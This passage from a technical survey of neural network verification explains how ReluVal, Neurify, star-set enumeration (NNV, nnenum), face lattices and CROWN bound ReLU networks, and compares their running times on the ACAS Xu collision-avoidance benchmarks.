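4. If it does not, cut the most influential input's range in half and add the two new boxes to the list.
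5. Answer UNSAT when no boxes remain, or give up after a preset number of iterations.

On the expression above, ReluVal needs three cuts. The first, at z = 1, leaves a bound of 0 on the right-hand part and 3 on the left. The second and third cuts, at z = −0.5 and z = 0.25, reduce the largest remaining bound to 0.75, which proves the property.

To find the most influential input, ReluVal works backwards from the outputs. The slope of a ReLU is 1 if the neuron is active, 0 if it is inactive and between 0 and 1 if it is unstable. Multiplying these slopes by the weights, layer by layer, gives a range for how steeply the output can respond to each input. An input's influence score is the largest absolute slope in that range times the width of the input's interval. In the steering example, x has slope 1 and width 2, so it scores 2, while y has slope 2 and width 4, so it scores 8. ReluVal would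 therefore correctly cut y.

The score can also lead to a poor choice of input to split. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) point out in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* that neither an input's slope nor its width is a good measure of how much overestimation it causes. An input may strongly affect the output through stable neurons alone, where the symbolic bounds are exact, so splitting that input gains nothing.

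ReluVal can also use the slope ranges from the same backward pass to avoid repeated splitting. If the range of slopes for an input does not include zero, the output only rises or only falls as that input grows, so its extreme values lie at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal can then replace the range with its two end points instead of cutting it repeatedly. In the steering example, both slopes are positive, so evaluating the network at (4, 1) and (6, 5) gives the exact output range of 6 to 16.

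This argument is valid when a single inequality defines a violation, as in property 1. It can fail for property 3, where a violation requires "clear of conflict" to score below all four other advisories at once. If one of those conditions holds only towards the upper end of an input's range and another only towards the lower end, a violation can exist in the middle but at neither end.

### Convergence, rounding and idle threads

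Wang and colleagues also prove that cutting eventually removes the overestimate. Let w(X) be the width of the input region, and let L be a constant such that the calculated output range is never more than L times as wide as the inputs that produced it. If the program cuts every input's range into N equal pieces, the calculated output range exceeds the true one by at most

2L·w(X)/N

Doubling N halves this limit. N is the number of pieces each input is cut into, so five inputs give N⁵ boxes, and each halving takes 32 times as many. (The formula in Wang and colleagues' proof lists only N boxes, which would not cover the region.) The limit applies to plain intervals and uniform cuts. ReluVal usually needs far fewer boxes because its symbolic bounds are tighter and it stops cutting wherever the property is proved.

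Rounding could still make the bounds wrong. Suppose a neuron's output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, and the computer rounds both limits to zero. Multiplying by a weight of 1,000 in the next layer should give a range of 0.00001 to 0.00002, but the program would calculate zero. ReluVal therefore rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This outward rounding ensures that the calculated range always contains the true one, which is a stronger safeguard than the error monitoring in Reluplex.

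According to Wang and colleagues, Reluplex returned false counterexamples to property 2 on networks N4,2 and N5,3 because of rounding, and both networks satisfy the property. If so, only 33 of the 35 violations that Katz and colleagues reported for property 2 are real.

ReluVal is easy to run in parallel because processor cores can check different boxes without communicating. However, some parts of the input region need many more cuts than others, and in early tests a few threads kept refining difficult boxes while most of the others were idle. Starting a new thread for every box would have added too much scheduling work, so ReluVal identifies the parts of the search likely to go deepest and redistributes them among the threads.

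Splitting the input region can also show where a network fails. For one property of N4,1, Wang and colleagues let only the distance vary, from 400 to 10,000 feet, and set ReluVal to continue after it found a violation. It split the range into 262,144 pieces and proved 163,915 of them safe. All the violations were at distances above 6,402 feet. ReluVal also found a counterexample for each of 40 ACAS Xu instances with known violations. A standard gradient-based attack, which adjusts random inputs step by step, found counterexamples for 24 of them when given 50 starting points and for six when given ten.

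### Neurify keeps a line where ReluVal kept a constant

The successor, Neurify, changed what happens at unstable neurons and what the program splits. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, replaced ReluVal's constants with two parallel lines. For a neuron with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, Neurify bounds the output y by

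u·z/(u − l) ≤ y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

For z between −2 and 4, this gives (2/3)z ≤ y ≤ (2/3)(z + 2). The upper line is the same as in the linear relaxation in the first section. Both lines stay within 4/3 of the true output, whereas ReluVal's constant upper bound of 4 is off by 4 whenever the neuron is inactive.

More importantly, the lines still depend on the inputs. In the expression max(0, z) − max(0, −z) − z, the first term is at most (2/3)z + 4/3. The second ReLU has an input between −4 and 2, so its lower line is −z/3, and subtracting that adds z/3. The whole expression is therefore at most (2/3)z + 4/3 + z/3 − z. The terms in z cancel, leaving 4/3, the same bound that a linear program obtains from the full triangle. After one cut at z = 1, the bounds on the two halves are 2/3 and 0. Neurify's relaxation therefore needs only one cut, compared with three for ReluVal's constants.

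The lower line dips below zero, to −4/3 at z = −2, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. As Liu and colleagues note, the range that Neurify calculates for a neuron is therefore not always contained in ReluVal's. Neurify uses this slope because it minimises the largest error, as Wang and colleagues prove. The bound y ≥ 0 is off by 4 at z = 4, and y ≥ z is off by 2 at z = −2, but (2/3)z is off by only 4/3 at either end. By area, the measure used in the first section, Neurify's bound is second best, since the region between its lines has an area of 8, compared with 6 for y ≥ z and 12 for y ≥ 0. Several later verifiers choose between y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z by area instead.

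In deeper layers, z has separate lower and upper expressions, and Neurify relaxes each one over its own range. Suppose the lower expression ranges from −4 to 1 and the upper one from −1 to 4. A relaxation over the combined range, from −4 to 4, would have a maximum error of 2. Relaxing the two expressions separately reduces it to 0.8.

### Splitting neurons with a linear programming solver

Neurify's second change was to split on unstable neurons instead of input ranges, a method that Wang and colleagues call directed constraint refinement. The change was meant to handle networks with many inputs. ReluVal always timed out on networks that recognise handwritten digits once the permitted change to each of the 784 pixels reached 5.

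Neurify ranks the unstable neurons by how strongly they can affect the output, using the same kind of backward pass as ReluVal, and picks the highest. It then considers the cases z ≤ 0 and z > 0 separately, where z is the input to that neuron's ReLU. For each case, it passes three sets of linear constraints to the solver lp_solve: the limits on the inputs, the conditions from the splits made so far, and the condition that the symbolic bounds allow a violation.

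If these constraints have no solution, the property holds in that case. Otherwise, the solver returns an input that might violate the property, and Neurify runs the real network on it. If the network violates the property, the search ends with SAT. If not, the relaxation is still too loose, so Neurify splits another neuron. The solver's inputs are better guesses than ReluVal's midpoints because the bounds permit a violation at those inputs.

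Because z is expressed in terms of the network's inputs, a condition such as z ≤ 0 also cuts the input region. Unlike in ReluVal, the cut can run at an angle across several inputs, so the parts are no longer boxes. Neurify therefore needs a solver to find the maximum of a linear expression over each part, because checking the sign of each coefficient is enough only for a box.

When z has different lower and upper expressions, the split needs three cases, which Liu and colleagues describe: both expressions are non-negative, both are non-positive, or the lower is negative and the upper is positive. In the third case, Neurify can use 0 as the lower bound and keep the upper expression unchanged, so this neuron again adds no error.

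Like other forms of ReLU splitting, this search always ends. On 37 ACAS Xu proofs, Wang and colleagues found that Neurify's running time grew exponentially with search depth. Neurify still redistributes work among its threads and rounds outward, but lp_solve uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### Times on 15 properties

The ReluVal paper compared ReluVal with Reluplex on the ten properties from 2017 and five new ones. Each new property was tested on one or two networks, and most concern either distant intruders or nearby intruders on one side. The Neurify paper reprinted those times and added Neurify's. Times in the table are totals in seconds over the networks listed, and ">" marks totals that include Reluplex timeouts.

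| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify | Reluplex ÷ ReluVal | ReluVal ÷ Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | 459 | >30 | 32 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 55 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 21 | 107 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 | 4,729 | 31 |
| 7 | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | 564 | >9 | 16 |
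| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 33 | 1,069 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 | 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 1.2 | 2,165 | 9 |
| 11 | 1 | 4,395 | 28 | 0.6 | 158 | 45 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 24,580 | 0.8 |
| 13 | 1 | >172,800 | 148 | 38 | >1,166 | 4 |
| 14 | 2 | >172,811 | 289 | 23 | >598 | 13 |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 92 | 36 | 10 |

The Reluplex times are 12 to 24% longer than those Katz and colleagues published for properties 3 to 6, 9 and 10. The time for property 8 is almost exactly 12 hours, which looks like a time limit, although neither paper marks it as one.

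Property 6 had the largest drop in verification time among the original ten. It had the longest single proof in 2017. In this rerun, Reluplex took 61 hours, ReluVal 47 seconds and Neurify a second and a half. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, took ReluVal two and a half hours and Neurify nine minutes.

ReluVal gained little elsewhere. On property 2, it took 117,243 seconds, 5% less than Reluplex's 123,420. Nearly all of the property's instances are violations, and testing only midpoints may be a poor way to find counterexamples. Neurify was seven times as fast, but property 2 still took up 85% of its time across all 15 properties.

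Property 3 holds on every network tested, and ReluVal was less than twice as fast as Reluplex at proving it, at about 450 seconds per network. Neurify reduced this to 14 seconds. Property 4 covers the same ranges of distance and angle, yet ReluVal proved it in about ten seconds per network. One difference is that property 4 fixes the intruder's relative heading at zero, which leaves only four inputs to split. Reluplex was also faster on property 4 than on property 3, but only by a factor of 2.5. A property that one verifier proves quickly may therefore be slow for another.

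Neurify settled all 178 ACAS Xu instances within the one-hour limit for each. It proved that the property held in 141 and found violations in the other 37. The instances covered all 36 networks tested on property 2, including the two for which Reluplex had returned false counterexamples.

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal is on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, and that it took four hours to verify a property that Reluplex had failed to settle in more than five days. The two times match property 1, where both are totals over 45 networks. Wang and colleagues claim that Neurify is on average 20 times faster than ReluVal. In the introduction to the Neurify paper, they also claim an average speedup of 5,000 over Reluplex, but in the results section they change this to "up to 5,000", although several ratios in their table are higher. They list 16 processor cores for ReluVal (eight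 in that paper's abstract) and eight for Neurify.

Other researchers have confirmed Neurify's speed on property 1. It took 558 seconds in the test by Wu and colleagues, close to the original 459. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports that Neurify proved the property for all 45 networks, while Marabou timed out on 13. Its comparison includes a version of Neurify that the researchers had restricted to a single thread.

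### The dependency problem between neurons

Symbolic expressions prevent the analysis from treating an input as being at both ends of its range at once, but they don't prevent this for hidden neurons. Suppose the neuron with z between −2 and 4 feeds two active neurons in the next layer, and the output subtracts one from the other. If both pass on the first neuron's output y unchanged, the result is y − y = 0. But Neurify uses the upper line for the first y and the lower line for the second, so it calculates an upper bound of (2/3)(z + 2) − (2/3)z = 4/3.

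One remedy is to treat the output y of an unstable neuron as a new input. The bounds of later neurons then contain y itself, so y − y cancels, and the program substitutes the two lines for y only at the end. This idea comes from *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a program that bounds the difference between the outputs of two similar networks. However, every extra variable makes the expressions longer and can prevent earlier variables from cancelling.

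Kern and colleagues built a verifier called DPNeurifyFV on this basis. It adds at most 20 new variables, for up to half of the neurons in a layer that are not inactive, and gives priority to unstable neurons with wide ranges. Like ReluVal, it splits inputs, but it scores each input by how much a split would tighten the bounds on all unstable neurons in total. To look for a counterexample, it tests the input point where the symbolic upper bound on the violation is highest. It has already found this point while calculating the bound, so this better guess takes no extra work.

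On properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per instance, DPNeurifyFV found 45 violations and completed 133 proofs in a total of 52.7 seconds. It is not a complete verifier, and it left two instances unsettled. The proofs took 40 seconds, whereas Neurify had needed 1,114 seconds on eight cores for the 129 proofs on properties 1, 3 and 4. Newer or more parallel hardware cannot explain that difference, because Kern and colleagues ran DPNeurifyFV on a single thread of an Intel Core i7-2600, a desktop processor first sold in 2011.

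VeriNet, from Imperial College London, also continues this line of work. According to its developers in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), it combines symbolic bounds with a linear programming solver, splits neurons as Neurify does, and searches for counterexamples by following the network's gradient. It chooses which neuron to split based partly on how the split would tighten the relaxations in later layers.

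## Enumerating a network's linear pieces with star sets: NNV and nnenum

ReluVal and Neurify calculate bounds that usually include outputs the network cannot produce, so both programs keep splitting until these extra outputs no longer affect the result. Path enumeration instead divides the input region into the pieces on which the network is a single linear function, calculates the exact outputs of each piece and checks whether any are unsafe. Each piece corresponds to one path, a combination of active and inactive ReLUs that some input in the region produces.

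To do this, a program has to carry a very large number of sets through the layers. A set described by linear inequalities is easy to cut in two, while a set described by its corners is easy to apply a layer's weights to. Star sets make it unnecessary to convert back and forth between the two descriptions, as an early version of the method did. Tran and colleagues found that the conversions took so long that this version timed out on most ACAS Xu networks.

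### What a star set stores

A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix G whose columns are called generators, and a polytope P defined by linear inequalities. It represents all points

x = c + Gα, with α in P

At the start, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P is the input box, so α is the network's input. It remains the input in every later layer, so for ACAS Xu it has five entries even when x stands for the 50 values of a hidden layer.

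Applying a layer's weights W and constants b changes the centre to Wc + b and the generators to WG, and leaves P as it is. Between two hidden layers of ACAS Xu, that means multiplying a 50-by-50 matrix by six columns. Cutting the set with a condition d·x ≤ e adds one inequality to P and leaves c and G as they are:

(dG)α ≤ e − d·c

The slow operation is finding the lowest or highest value a neuron can take, because this requires solving a linear program over P.

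A zonotope is a star set whose polytope is a box with every coordinate between −1 and 1. Its maximum in a direction v is v·c plus the sum of |v·g| over all generators g, which takes almost no time to calculate. But a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it generally cannot represent what remains of a set after a cut.

### One layer and one split

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and its neurons compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 3. Applying the weights and biases gives a star set with centre (0, 3) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), while P is still the square of inputs.

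The second neuron lies between 1 and 5, so it is active. The first lies between −2 and 2, so it is unstable and the program cuts the set where z₁ = 0. In terms of α, the cut is α₁ + α₂ = 0, a diagonal of the square.

| Part | Added to P | Centre | Generators | Exact outputs of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron active | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 3) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | Triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 5), (2, 3) |
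| First neuron inactive | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | Line from (0, 1) to (0, 5) |

In the inactive part, the ReLU outputs 0, so the program sets the first entry of the centre and of each generator to zero. It then passes both star sets to the next layer.

Suppose the network ends here, its output is the sum of the two neurons, and the property requires that sum to be at most 5.5. The sum's maximum is exactly 5 on each part, so the property holds. If the property failed, the program could add the unsafe condition to P and find every input that violates it, because P describes inputs.

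The approximate star method avoids the split. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes both the exact and approximate methods. The approximate method adds a coordinate α₃ for the neuron's output and confines it to the triangle of the linear relaxation, which here means α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ z₁ and α₃ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2. This produces one star set instead of two, but at the input (1, −1), where z₁ is 0, α₃ can be as high as 1 instead of 0. The calculated maximum of the sum rises to 6, which is too high to prove the property.

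### How many paths there are

Each unstable neuron can double the number of star sets, so a network with N neurons could have 2^N paths. In practice there are far fewer, because every cut makes P smaller, which leaves more of the later neurons stable.

For property 3, Tran and colleagues counted between 88 paths (on N5,7) and 70,631 (on N1,1), with a total of about 297,000 over all 45 networks. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) reports between 39,810 and 1,295,596 paths per network in the much larger region that properties 1 and 2 share. Even the highest count is tiny compared with 2^300.

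Neither the size of the region nor the number of neurons reliably predicts the number of paths. N1,1 has fewer paths in the large region of property 1 (39,810) than in the narrow region of property 3. Yang and colleagues also tested networks that combine a controller with a model of the system it controls. Two of these, with 1,427 and 2,292 neurons, both had 25,312 paths.

### NNV on properties 3 and 4

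NNV is a MATLAB toolbox developed mainly at Vanderbilt University. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that in the 2019 experiments on ACAS Xu, NNV's exact star-set method was almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on average, and over 70 times faster than the method based on converting polyhedra. The approximate star-set method was about 118 times faster than Reluplex.

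In 2020 Tran and colleagues tested an improved version on all 45 networks, using four cores. Their results table marks safe networks as UNSAT. The table below gives total times in seconds and counts an instance as settled if the method returned SAT or UNSAT.

| Method | Property 3: settled | Seconds | Property 4: settled | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | 45 | 1,371 | 45 | 470 |
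| Approximate star sets | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| ReluVal | 45 | 416 | 45 | 27 |
| Reluplex | 45 | 28,454 | 45 | 11,880 |

Exact star sets were 21 and 25 times as fast as Reluplex. Part of the speedup came from running in parallel, since Yang and colleagues report identical totals for Reluplex and note that they ran it without parallelism. ReluVal was 3 times as fast as exact star sets on property 3 and 17 times as fast on property 4.

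The approximate method looks much better in the table than it would be in use, because it mostly succeeded on instances that were already easy for the exact method. On property 3 it failed to prove 13 of the 42 safe networks, and those 13 account for 85% of the exact method's time. Running the approximate method first, and the exact method only where it failed, would have cut the total time by about a tenth.

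### How nnenum reduces the work per path

Bak et al. presented nnenum in 2020, a Python program that enumerates the same paths as NNV but does much less work on each one. Most of its improvements reduce the number of linear programs it solves.

nnenum's first improvement is to search depth first. NNV finishes one layer for all star sets before it starts the next, so it reaches the network's outputs only at the end. nnenum always continues with the set that has advanced furthest, so it completes some paths early and can stop as soon as one violates the property. This order raised the number of instances solved within ten minutes from about 90 to 120. On safe networks it saves little time, because nnenum has to complete every path anyway, but it needs less memory for waiting sets.

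The next improvement reduces the number of linear programs needed to test whether a neuron is stable. The simplest test solves two, one for the neuron's lowest value and one for its highest. nnenum needs only one, because it stores a sample point inside each star set and carries it through the layers. If the neuron is positive at that point, nnenum solves only for the lowest value. If that value is also positive, the neuron is active. If it is negative, the neuron is unstable, because the sample shows that it can also be positive. After a split, the point where the linear program found the opposite sign becomes the sample for the other part.

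nnenum can often avoid even that one linear program by keeping a zonotope around each star set. The zonotope goes through the same weights as the star set but ignores the cuts, so it always contains the star set and may be larger. If the zonotope shows that a neuron cannot change sign, the neuron is stable. Only if the zonotope includes both signs does nnenum solve a linear program.

nnenum checks all 50 neurons of a layer for stability as soon as it has applied the weights, before it splits on any of them. A neuron that is stable at this point stays stable in every smaller set that later splits produce. If nnenum waited until it reached the neuron, and ten earlier neurons in the layer had each split every set, it would have to repeat the check on 1,024 sets. But nnenum has to recalculate the bounds of unstable neurons after each split, and the net gain on ACAS Xu was small.

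The zonotope does not include the cuts, so it becomes less useful as they accumulate. nnenum therefore tries to shrink the zonotope's box after each cut. If the box is the square from the example and the new condition is α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1, neither coordinate can be negative. Each range shrinks from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], which removes three quarters of the square's area. This needs only simple arithmetic because nnenum processes one condition at a time.

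Checking conditions one at a time can miss a reduction. Neither α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 nor α₂ ≤ α₁ shrinks the square by itself, but together they rule out any positive α₂. Finding the smallest box takes two linear programs per input, or ten for ACAS Xu, and Bak et al. found that checking conditions one at a time was faster overall.

None of these changes affects the answer, since nnenum still explores every path unless it finds a violation. Unlike ReluVal, which rounds its bounds outward to stay sound, nnenum does not guard against rounding errors in its linear programs.

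### nnenum against the other tools in 2020

Bak et al. compared the finished version of nnenum with Marabou in its parallel mode, Neurify and NNV on properties 1 to 4, using a laptop with a six-core, 12-thread Intel Xeon processor. Only nnenum solved each of the 180 instances within ten minutes, and no two tools gave contradictory results.

One of the hardest proofs is property 2 on N4,2, where every tool in an earlier evaluation had timed out or run out of memory. nnenum explored 484,555 paths in 655 seconds with a single thread on the laptop, and took about 15 seconds on a rented server with 48 cores. Yang and colleagues counted 484,417 paths for the same network and region, and the close match is a useful check on both programs.

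Neurify was clearly faster on property 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500. On N1,1, for example, the score never reaches 1. Even a very loose bound therefore proves the property, but nnenum explores every path however far the outputs are from the limit. On properties 2 to 4, nnenum was faster on instances that took more than about two seconds. Neurify was faster on the easier ones, partly because it is a C++ program, while nnenum needed 0.6 seconds just to start Python. Neurify could verify 80 instances in that time.

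Property 9 shows how much the implementation matters. NNV and nnenum both explored 338,600 paths on N3,3, but NNV took about 150 times as long. nnenum was also much faster than Neurify and ERAN. ERAN could run only on this ACAS Xu property, and it used a partition of the input region chosen in advance. Bak et al. point out that anyone who compared NNV with Neurify and ERAN would have concluded that path enumeration is slower for this property.

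The two programs use different languages and different solvers, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the 150-fold difference. nnenum's free solver, GLPK, probably doesn't explain it either, because Bak et al. expect GLPK to be slower than the commercial solver Gurobi.

nnenum also finished the remaining ACAS Xu properties, as did Neurify, and neither was always faster. For property 7, which covers the whole input space, nnenum went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

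### Checking corners instead of solving linear programs

Yang and colleagues look for unstable neurons without using linear programs. They store each piece of the input region as a face lattice, which lists the piece's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces and records which faces contain which others. To test a neuron, the program calculates its value at every corner. The neuron is unstable on that piece if some values are positive and others negative.

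The face lattice makes the subsequent split fast. The program finds every edge that runs from a corner where the neuron's value is positive to one where it is negative, and places a new corner where the value is zero. It then uses the lattice to determine how the new corners connect, so it doesn't have to compute the shape of the two parts from scratch. Applying a layer's weights changes the corners' coordinates but not their connections.

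The method depends on the network having few inputs. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners and 243 faces of all dimensions, including the box itself. The box for a 784-pixel image would have 2^784 corners.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on all 45 networks, with eight processors and a limit of five hours per instance. The times are totals in seconds.

| Property | Face lattices | ReluVal | NNV, exact star sets |
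|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,312 | 467 | 31 timeouts |
| 2 | 255, after property 1 | 28,019 | 31 timeouts |
| 3 | 511 | 759 | 7,457 |
| 4 | 296 | 56 | 1,157 |

Property 2 took only 255 seconds because the program reused the output sets it had already calculated for property 1, which has the same input region. Checking both properties took about as long with face lattices (31,567 seconds) as with ReluVal (28,486 seconds).

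The NNV column is less reliable than the others. Its times for the individual networks add up to about 6,600 seconds for property 3 and 2,500 for property 4, and neither sum matches the total given. The times are also several times longer than those of Tran and colleagues, who used only four cores of the same processor model. Yang and colleagues may have run an older version of NNV, since the 2020 release solves fewer linear programs than its predecessor. If NNV's own figure of 1,371 seconds is the fairer comparison for property 3, the face-lattice method was 2.7 times as fast but used twice as many processors.

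ReluVal spent 98% of its time for property 2 on three networks. Those three show where enumeration is the better choice:

| Network | Property 2 | ReluVal, seconds | Face lattices, all output sets, seconds | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3,3 | Holds | 6,166 | 614 | 341,409 |
| N4,2 | Holds | 7,842 | 927 | 484,417 |
| N5,3 | Violated | 13,524 | 232 | 125,749 |

On most of the other networks, ReluVal found a counterexample in less than a second. When a proof has little margin or a counterexample is hard to find, a program that relies on bounds has to cut the region into smaller and smaller boxes. The number of linear pieces does not depend on the property, so enumeration takes about as long whether the margin is wide or narrow.

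The result for N5,3 also corrects a report by Wang and colleagues that this network satisfies property 2 and that Reluplex's counterexample was false. In the later test, face lattices, NNV and ReluVal itself all found a violation, so 34 of the original 36 networks violate the property. Yang and colleagues did find a false counterexample from Reluplex on another network, N1,7. Its "clear of conflict" score was the lowest, at zero, but a violation requires that score to be the highest.

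Because face lattices describe pieces of the input region, the method can also return every violating input. For property 2 on N1,2, the violating inputs fill 104 polytopes.

### Moving from one piece to its neighbours

NNV, nnenum and face-lattice methods all start from the whole input region and divide it as it passes through the layers. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that instead starts from a single input and works outwards.

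The program first runs the network on the starting point and records which ReLUs are active. These states define the piece of the input region that contains the point. To find its neighbours, the program changes one neuron's state at a time and solves a linear program to check whether any input produces the new combination. If one does, the program adds the combination to a queue. It repeats the process for each combination in the queue until the queue is empty. The network is linear inside each piece, so checking the property there is easy.

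In deeper networks, switching a neuron in the first layer changes the formulas for all later layers, so the search works in levels. It moves between the pieces created by the first layer, and within each of them between the smaller pieces created by the second, and so on. At each level it first discards the neurons that are stable over the whole region under study, since switching them cannot lead to a neighbouring piece.

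Xu and colleagues verified properties 2, 3 and 4 on all 45 networks with a Python program. It found every violation of properties 3 and 4 in the first piece it visited. For property 2, it identified most of the violating networks after visiting 10,000 pieces, although the full region contains about 40,000 to 1.3 million.

Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, also move from piece to piece and stop at the first unsafe one. They also tested their tool on ACAS Xu networks. Stopping early saves time only when the property is false, and nnenum's depth-first order offers a similar advantage. To prove a property, these searches must still visit every piece.

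Antal and colleagues implemented NNV's exact algorithm in C++ and extended it to other piecewise linear activation functions, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. They warn that the algorithm scales poorly because the number of star sets can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Adding overapproximation to nnenum

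The comparison on property 1 had shown that nnenum's main weakness was enumerating every path even when a rough bound would have been enough. *nnenum* (2021) describes a later version that uses abstraction refinement. This version first calculates a set that is larger than the true one but quick to obtain, and does more exact work only if that set is inconclusive.

At any point in the search, nnenum can relax the unstable ReLUs and carry the current star set through the rest of the network without splitting it. If the resulting set contains no unsafe outputs, all the paths below that point are safe and nnenum skips them. Otherwise, it makes an exact split of the star set on one neuron and tries again on each part.

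In the two-neuron example, relaxing the first neuron gave a maximum of 6 for the sum. If the property allowed sums up to 10, this bound would prove it without a split. With a limit of 5.5, the first attempt fails, but after one split both parts have an exact maximum of 5, which is within the limit.

Trying the approximation only once, on the whole input region, would have helped little on ACAS Xu. When Bak et al. tested NNV's approximate method in 2020, it verified only 68 of the 180 instances, and exact enumeration solved all of those quickly too. The largest saving was on property 3 with N3,3, where the time fell from 3.1 seconds to 1.2. Repeating the attempt after each split is more effective because smaller sets have fewer unstable neurons and tighter relaxations. A successful attempt can avoid the enumeration of thousands of paths, although failed attempts add to the running time.

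This change made nnenum a branch and bound verifier that splits on ReLUs, like Neurify. It enumerates every path only if no approximation succeeds. Bak et al. had already concluded that large image networks would need this kind of approach, because the paths quickly become too numerous to enumerate.

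## Branch and bound on GPUs: alpha-beta-CROWN

By 2021 nnenum, like Neurify before it, bounded a network's output, split the problem into subproblems if the bound was inconclusive, and then bounded those. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues had already argued in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) that Reluplex works the same way. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN also uses this method, but it bounds many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

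### Verification as minimisation

Bunel and colleagues add a layer to the network so that its single output is the margin by which the property holds. The property holds if the smallest output over the input region is positive, and if that output is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. Extra layers can combine several conditions into one margin, so a single search can cover all four pieces of property 5's unsafe set.

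A branch and bound program then has to choose which subproblem to take next, how to split it and how to bound it. Reluplex looks for an input with a negative margin by repairing ReLUs, and it splits the ones it has repaired most often. It computes its bound from a looser relaxation than the triangle in the first section, because it caps an unstable neuron's output at the constant u instead of at a sloping line. For z between −2 and 4, this allows outputs up to 4 at z = 0, while the triangle allows outputs up to 4/3.

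Bunel and colleagues built several verifiers on this pattern. The best of them, BaBSB, splits inputs and recalculates the bounds of every neuron on each new box. In a step they call smart branching, it chooses which input to split by trying a cut on each one, calculating a quick, rough bound for the resulting parts and keeping the cut with the best result.

BaBSB and Reluplex each ran on 188 ACAS properties, using a single core of an Intel i7-5930K and a limit of two hours per property. Reluplex settled 149 of them (79.26%). BaBSB settled 185 (98.40%) within one hour, and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. Since both programs used the same single-core setup, neither hardware nor parallelism explains the difference.

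On a sample of 20 properties, BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex, but it needed far fewer subproblems. Much of that time probably went into solving linear programs, since calculating a lower and an upper bound for each of 300 neurons can take up to 600 of them. The next step was to get useful bounds without solving linear programs.

### The backward pass

CROWN, a method from 2018, calculates a bound by working backwards from the output to the inputs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, illustrate it with a network that has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. Its two hidden neurons and its output are

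z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6

z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

f = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂)

The property requires f to be at least 0. CROWN looks for a lower bound on f as follows:

1. Bound the hidden neurons. Here z₁ lies between −2 and 22 and z₂ between −13 and 5, so both are unstable.
2. Replace each ReLU by a line. The first has a positive coefficient in f, so a lower bound on f needs its lower line, for which the example uses z₁. The second has a negative coefficient, so it needs its upper line, (5/18)(z₂ + 13).
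3. Substitute the formulas for z₁ and z₂. This gives f ≥ −(7/18)x₁ − (121/18)x₂ + 13/3.
4. Minimise over the box. Both coefficients are negative, so the minimum is at the upper limits, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and equals −19/6.

The bound does not prove the property, which is false because f is −1 at that same point. A verifier that ran the network there would find the counterexample at once.

In a deeper network, the second and third steps repeat for every layer. The program multiplies the current coefficients by the layer's weights, scales each neuron's coefficient by the slope of its chosen line and moves one layer back. Apart from the constants, the result is a product of matrices:

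W₇ D₆ W₆ ⋯ D₁ W₁

Each W holds a layer's weights, and each D holds slopes on its diagonal.

ReluVal and Neurify also end with linear expressions in the inputs, but they build them forwards from the inputs, so they must choose a neuron's bounds before computing how later layers use it. Working backwards also avoids Neurify's error on y − y, the output that subtracts a neuron's value from itself. The backward pass first adds the coefficients of y to get 1 − 1 = 0, so it needs no line and the bound is exactly 0.

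The slopes in D depend on each neuron's lower and upper bounds. To compute these bounds, the program treats each hidden neuron as an output and runs a backward pass from it. It can process all 50 neurons of a layer together, as the rows of one matrix. For an ACAS Xu network, this takes 36 matrix products, or about 2.7 million multiplications per box.

### Alpha: tuning the lower lines

CROWN uses a fixed rule to pick α, the slope of an unstable neuron's lower line. In *Fast and Complete*, Kaidi Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead optimise α separately for each unstable neuron, a method known as alpha-CROWN. (A different group developed the search from piece to piece in the previous section.)

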